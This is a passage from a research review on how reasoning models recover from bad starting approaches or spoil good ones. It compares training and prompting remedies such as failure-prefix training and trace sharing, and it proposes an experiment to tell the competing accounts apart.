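The researchers then tried to restore the lost openings, using 64 attempts on each of 100 problems:

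| Treatment at step 275 | Right on one attempt | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt to use a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Higher temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend some layers with step-50 weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking for variety barely helped. Blending the weights of nine late layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by about 37%, with no sign of lower accuracy. Splitting the attempts between the two models also increased the number of solutions found, but lowered single-attempt accuracy.

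Training data can also preserve variety. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on one example solution per problem found 47.1% of solutions, while one trained on eight examples per problem found 76.6%. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety either. In the open OLMo-3 series, the reinforcement learning stage raised single-attempt accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3% and coverage over 64 attempts from 78.4% to 82.8%.

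Other methods change the reinforcement learning itself. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) groups them into methods that keep token probabilities spread out, methods that reward pass@k directly, and changes to the data or training schedule. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) penalizes a model for dropping solutions it could produce before training, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) aims to include more of the distinct correct solutions in training.

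Coverage measures repetition across attempts. A model could vary its openings and still follow each one to the end, so restoring coverage helps a user who samples many times but doesn't necessarily help the model abandon a wrong approach within a single attempt.

### Training from wrong beginnings

Researchers can train recovery directly by starting a model partway through a failed solution and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with a model's own rare mistakes in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. GRPO, the training method described earlier, assigns no credit or blame when every attempt at a problem succeeds, so the model learns almost nothing from easy problems. Starting from a bad opening makes these problems hard enough for the model to learn from them again.

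They used a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 2,147 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one failed attempt and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then trained the model to continue from the cut from which its success rate was closest to 50%.

Training with the openings of failed attempts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the openings gave 40.7%, so the openings were responsible for the gain. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. Cutting every failed attempt at its midpoint gave 44.3% and avoided the compute-heavy search for the best cut.

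Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, took the wrong openings from a weaker model. Their method adjusts the length of the opening separately for each problem to keep the success rate near 75%. If ρ is the share of the failed solution that the model sees and a is its current success rate, the next share is

ρ + 0.2(a − 0.75),

kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees a further 5% of the failed solution next time. If only eight succeed, it sees 5% less.

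| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 39.6% |
| Correct openings from the weaker model | 36.6% |
| Random tokens as openings | 40.5% |
| The model's own wrong openings | 40.7% |
| Wrong openings from the weaker model | 42.2% |

The poor result with correct openings shows that the benefit doesn't come from merely starting partway through a solution. Random tokens gave about a third of the improvement, so some of it may come from learning to ignore any unhelpful text. The method also helped agents, raising success in new environments in ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, from 79.9% with ordinary GRPO to 88.1%. But responses in the mathematics training were 1.89 times as long, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the model had become worse at continuing from correct openings.

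A remedy may also come too late in a trace to help. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces at ten points and let the model continue from each. In the traces shown, the model's success rate was high from early cuts, then dropped sharply for later ones.

### Exchanging ideas between traces

A trace can also use information from other attempts at the same problem. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, the study that described the prefix dominance trap, proposed a method called LeaP. In LeaP, parallel traces pause at regular intervals to summarize their progress in at most 256 tokens, and each receives summaries from a few of the others. Sending a trace the summaries that differed most from its own usually worked better than sending it similar ones.

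For a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the loss from a bad opening fell from 19.88 points to 7.81. The researchers also compared single traces with votes over 32 traces, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

| R1-Distill-Qwen model | Single trace | Single trace with LeaP | Vote | Vote with LeaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
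| 14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

The single-trace gains are large, but each trace with LeaP uses work from the others, so a vote is the fairer comparison. Compared with a vote, LeaP changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +2.2 points, and one AIME problem is worth 1.1 points in these averages. Much of the benefit may come from spreading answers that a vote would have found anyway. Fine-tuning the models to use the summaries helped more. The 7B model's voting accuracy rose to 65.6%, while training on ordinary traces from the same source left it at 57.8%.

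With LeaP, QwQ-32B also had 16.4% fewer "aha" moments, which the researchers counted by keyword. Someone who counted only visible reconsideration might therefore wrongly conclude that LeaP makes models stay with their approach.

### Repairing more and spoiling more

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on side effects because they tested both whether models recover from wrong openings and whether they stick with right ones. They chose 131 MATH-500 questions that every tested model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own failed responses and, separately, from the first 30% of one of its successful ones. We can call a right answer after a failed opening a repair, and a wrong answer after a successful one a spoil.

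| Training | Right with no opening | Repaired failed opening | Spoiled successful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Same problems, no failed openings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 27.8% |
| Failed openings, chosen length | 53.4% | 46.9% | 34.5% |
| Failed openings, cut at the midpoint | 52.9% | 49.6% | 34.8% |

Training on failed openings raised both rates, as the one-scale account predicts, while training on medium-difficulty problems lowered both. The two gave similar overall accuracy, but the first made the model more likely to abandon its opening and the second made it less likely.

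With openings of chosen length, the trained model scored 8.6 points higher than the untrained model after failed openings and 4.8 points lower after successful ones. At those rates, training raises the overall score only if more than 4.8/(8.6 + 4.8), or about 36%, of openings come from failing traces. Far fewer of the untrained model's traces failed on the full MATH-500 test, yet training raised accuracy there from 83.5% to 86.6%. The loss after successful openings was therefore probably much smaller on easier questions.

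The comparison is less certain because each model continued from its own openings, and after training, a model's remaining failures might start with milder mistakes that are easier to repair. Giving every model the same openings would remove this problem. Training on both kinds of opening might also reduce the side effect, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested a mixture. In safety training, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) balances two opposite errors, using openings that are too permissive for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones.

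Prompts can have similar side effects. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. Every instruction lowered average accuracy, and more forceful ones increased the number of right answers spoiled by more than the number of wrong answers corrected. But most first answers were probably right, so the share of right answers spoiled and the share of wrong answers corrected may have risen by similar amounts.

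Reinforcement learning for self-correction should also be judged on both rates. *S²R* (2025), which trains models to check and correct their own answers, defines a measure for each. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods led to frequent self-correction but low accuracy, while its own methods led to less frequent self-correction and higher accuracy.

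### When leaving pays

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derived a condition for when a model should switch after a failed attempt. Suppose there are m approaches, the model starts with approach i with probability πᵢ, and that approach succeeds with probability θᵢ. After a failure, the model either tries the same approach again or, with probability ρ, switches to another one at random. The gain from switching over staying is

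ρ Σ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(average success of the other approaches − θᵢ).

Suppose a model starts with approach A 80% of the time and approach B otherwise. If A succeeds 30% of the time and B 60%, always switching after a failure, rather than retrying the same approach, raises the chance of success within two attempts by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.144, or 14.4 points. If the success rates are reversed, switching lowers it by 5.4 points. The effect of switching therefore depends on how often the model starts with its better approach.

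The formula assumes the model can detect when an attempt has failed, and Choraria and colleagues didn't test it on real switches. In a related experiment, refining a few openings mostly helped models trained further after pretraining, but it often harmed base models, which could gain more by trying other approaches.

Real systems also need different corrections. *TraceML* (2026) compared people with two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, as they developed machine-learning programs. People changed direction in 25% of the steps from one version to the next, Codex in 9%, and MLEvolve in 58%. People's changes led to improvement on average, while MLEvolve's gains and losses after changing direction roughly cancelled out. A remedy that encourages changing direction might therefore help Codex and harm MLEvolve.

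Models that judge their own answers better should avoid this trade-off. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* approximated perfect judgement by telling five models whether their first answers were right, without revealing the correct answers. The models kept 97–99.9% of their right answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection.

Users can't know in advance whether revising an answer will help, but Zhang trained classifiers to predict this from the first answer. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the classifier predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, however, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B missed a possible gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't confirm that every classifier was tested only on questions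 it hadn't been trained on.

### The missing test

We found no study that applies both kinds of remedy to both kinds of failure. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closest. Its software looks for sudden changes in a model's internal activity. If the activity resembles an earlier unstable state, the software inserts a sentence warning that the reasoning is looping. Otherwise, it inserts a sentence that points out the change of direction and prompts the model to check it against the problem.

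The study tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with unusual conditions that rule out the familiar solution. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 54.6% when the message matched the diagnosis, and to 53.9% when the two messages were swapped. Matching added less than one point, well within the variation between runs. But both messages interrupt the model, so neither makes it stay longer with an approach. The study also didn't sort problems by whether the model's first approach was sound.

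A full test would first collect one opening per problem from an untreated model. Researchers could then force the model to finish each opening without switching, as Peng and colleagues did when building SteadyThought. Repeating this many times would separate openings that usually lead to the right answer from those that rarely do. A second group of problems, chosen so that both sets of openings come from problems of similar overall difficulty, would help distinguish a bad opening from a hard problem.

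Every version of the model would then continue from the same openings, with a token limit high enough for nearly all traces to finish. One version would receive no treatment, and the others would each receive one of these:

- a remedy for staying longer, such as the thought-switching penalty;
- a remedy for leaving sooner, such as training on failed openings;
- a remedy for better judgement, such as a grader that estimates whether the current approach can work.

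The repair rate would be the share of bad openings that end in a right answer, and the spoil rate the share of good openings that end in a wrong one. Testing each remedy at several strengths would show whether all of them follow the same trade-off between the two rates. The rival accounts predict different results:

| Account | Staying longer | Leaving sooner | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
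| Two distinct failures | Spoiling falls, repair can stay the same | Repair rises, spoiling can stay the same | Either rate can improve alone |
| One scale | Both rates fall | Both rates rise | No escape from the same trade-off |
| Product of measurement | Effect depends on the scoring method | Effect depends on the scoring method | Effect depends on the scoring method |

Researchers would test the measurement account by scoring the same continuations by their final answers, by answers forced along the way, and by counts of visible switches. If a remedy seemed to correct indecision by one method and overcommitment by another, those labels would depend at least partly on the measurement.
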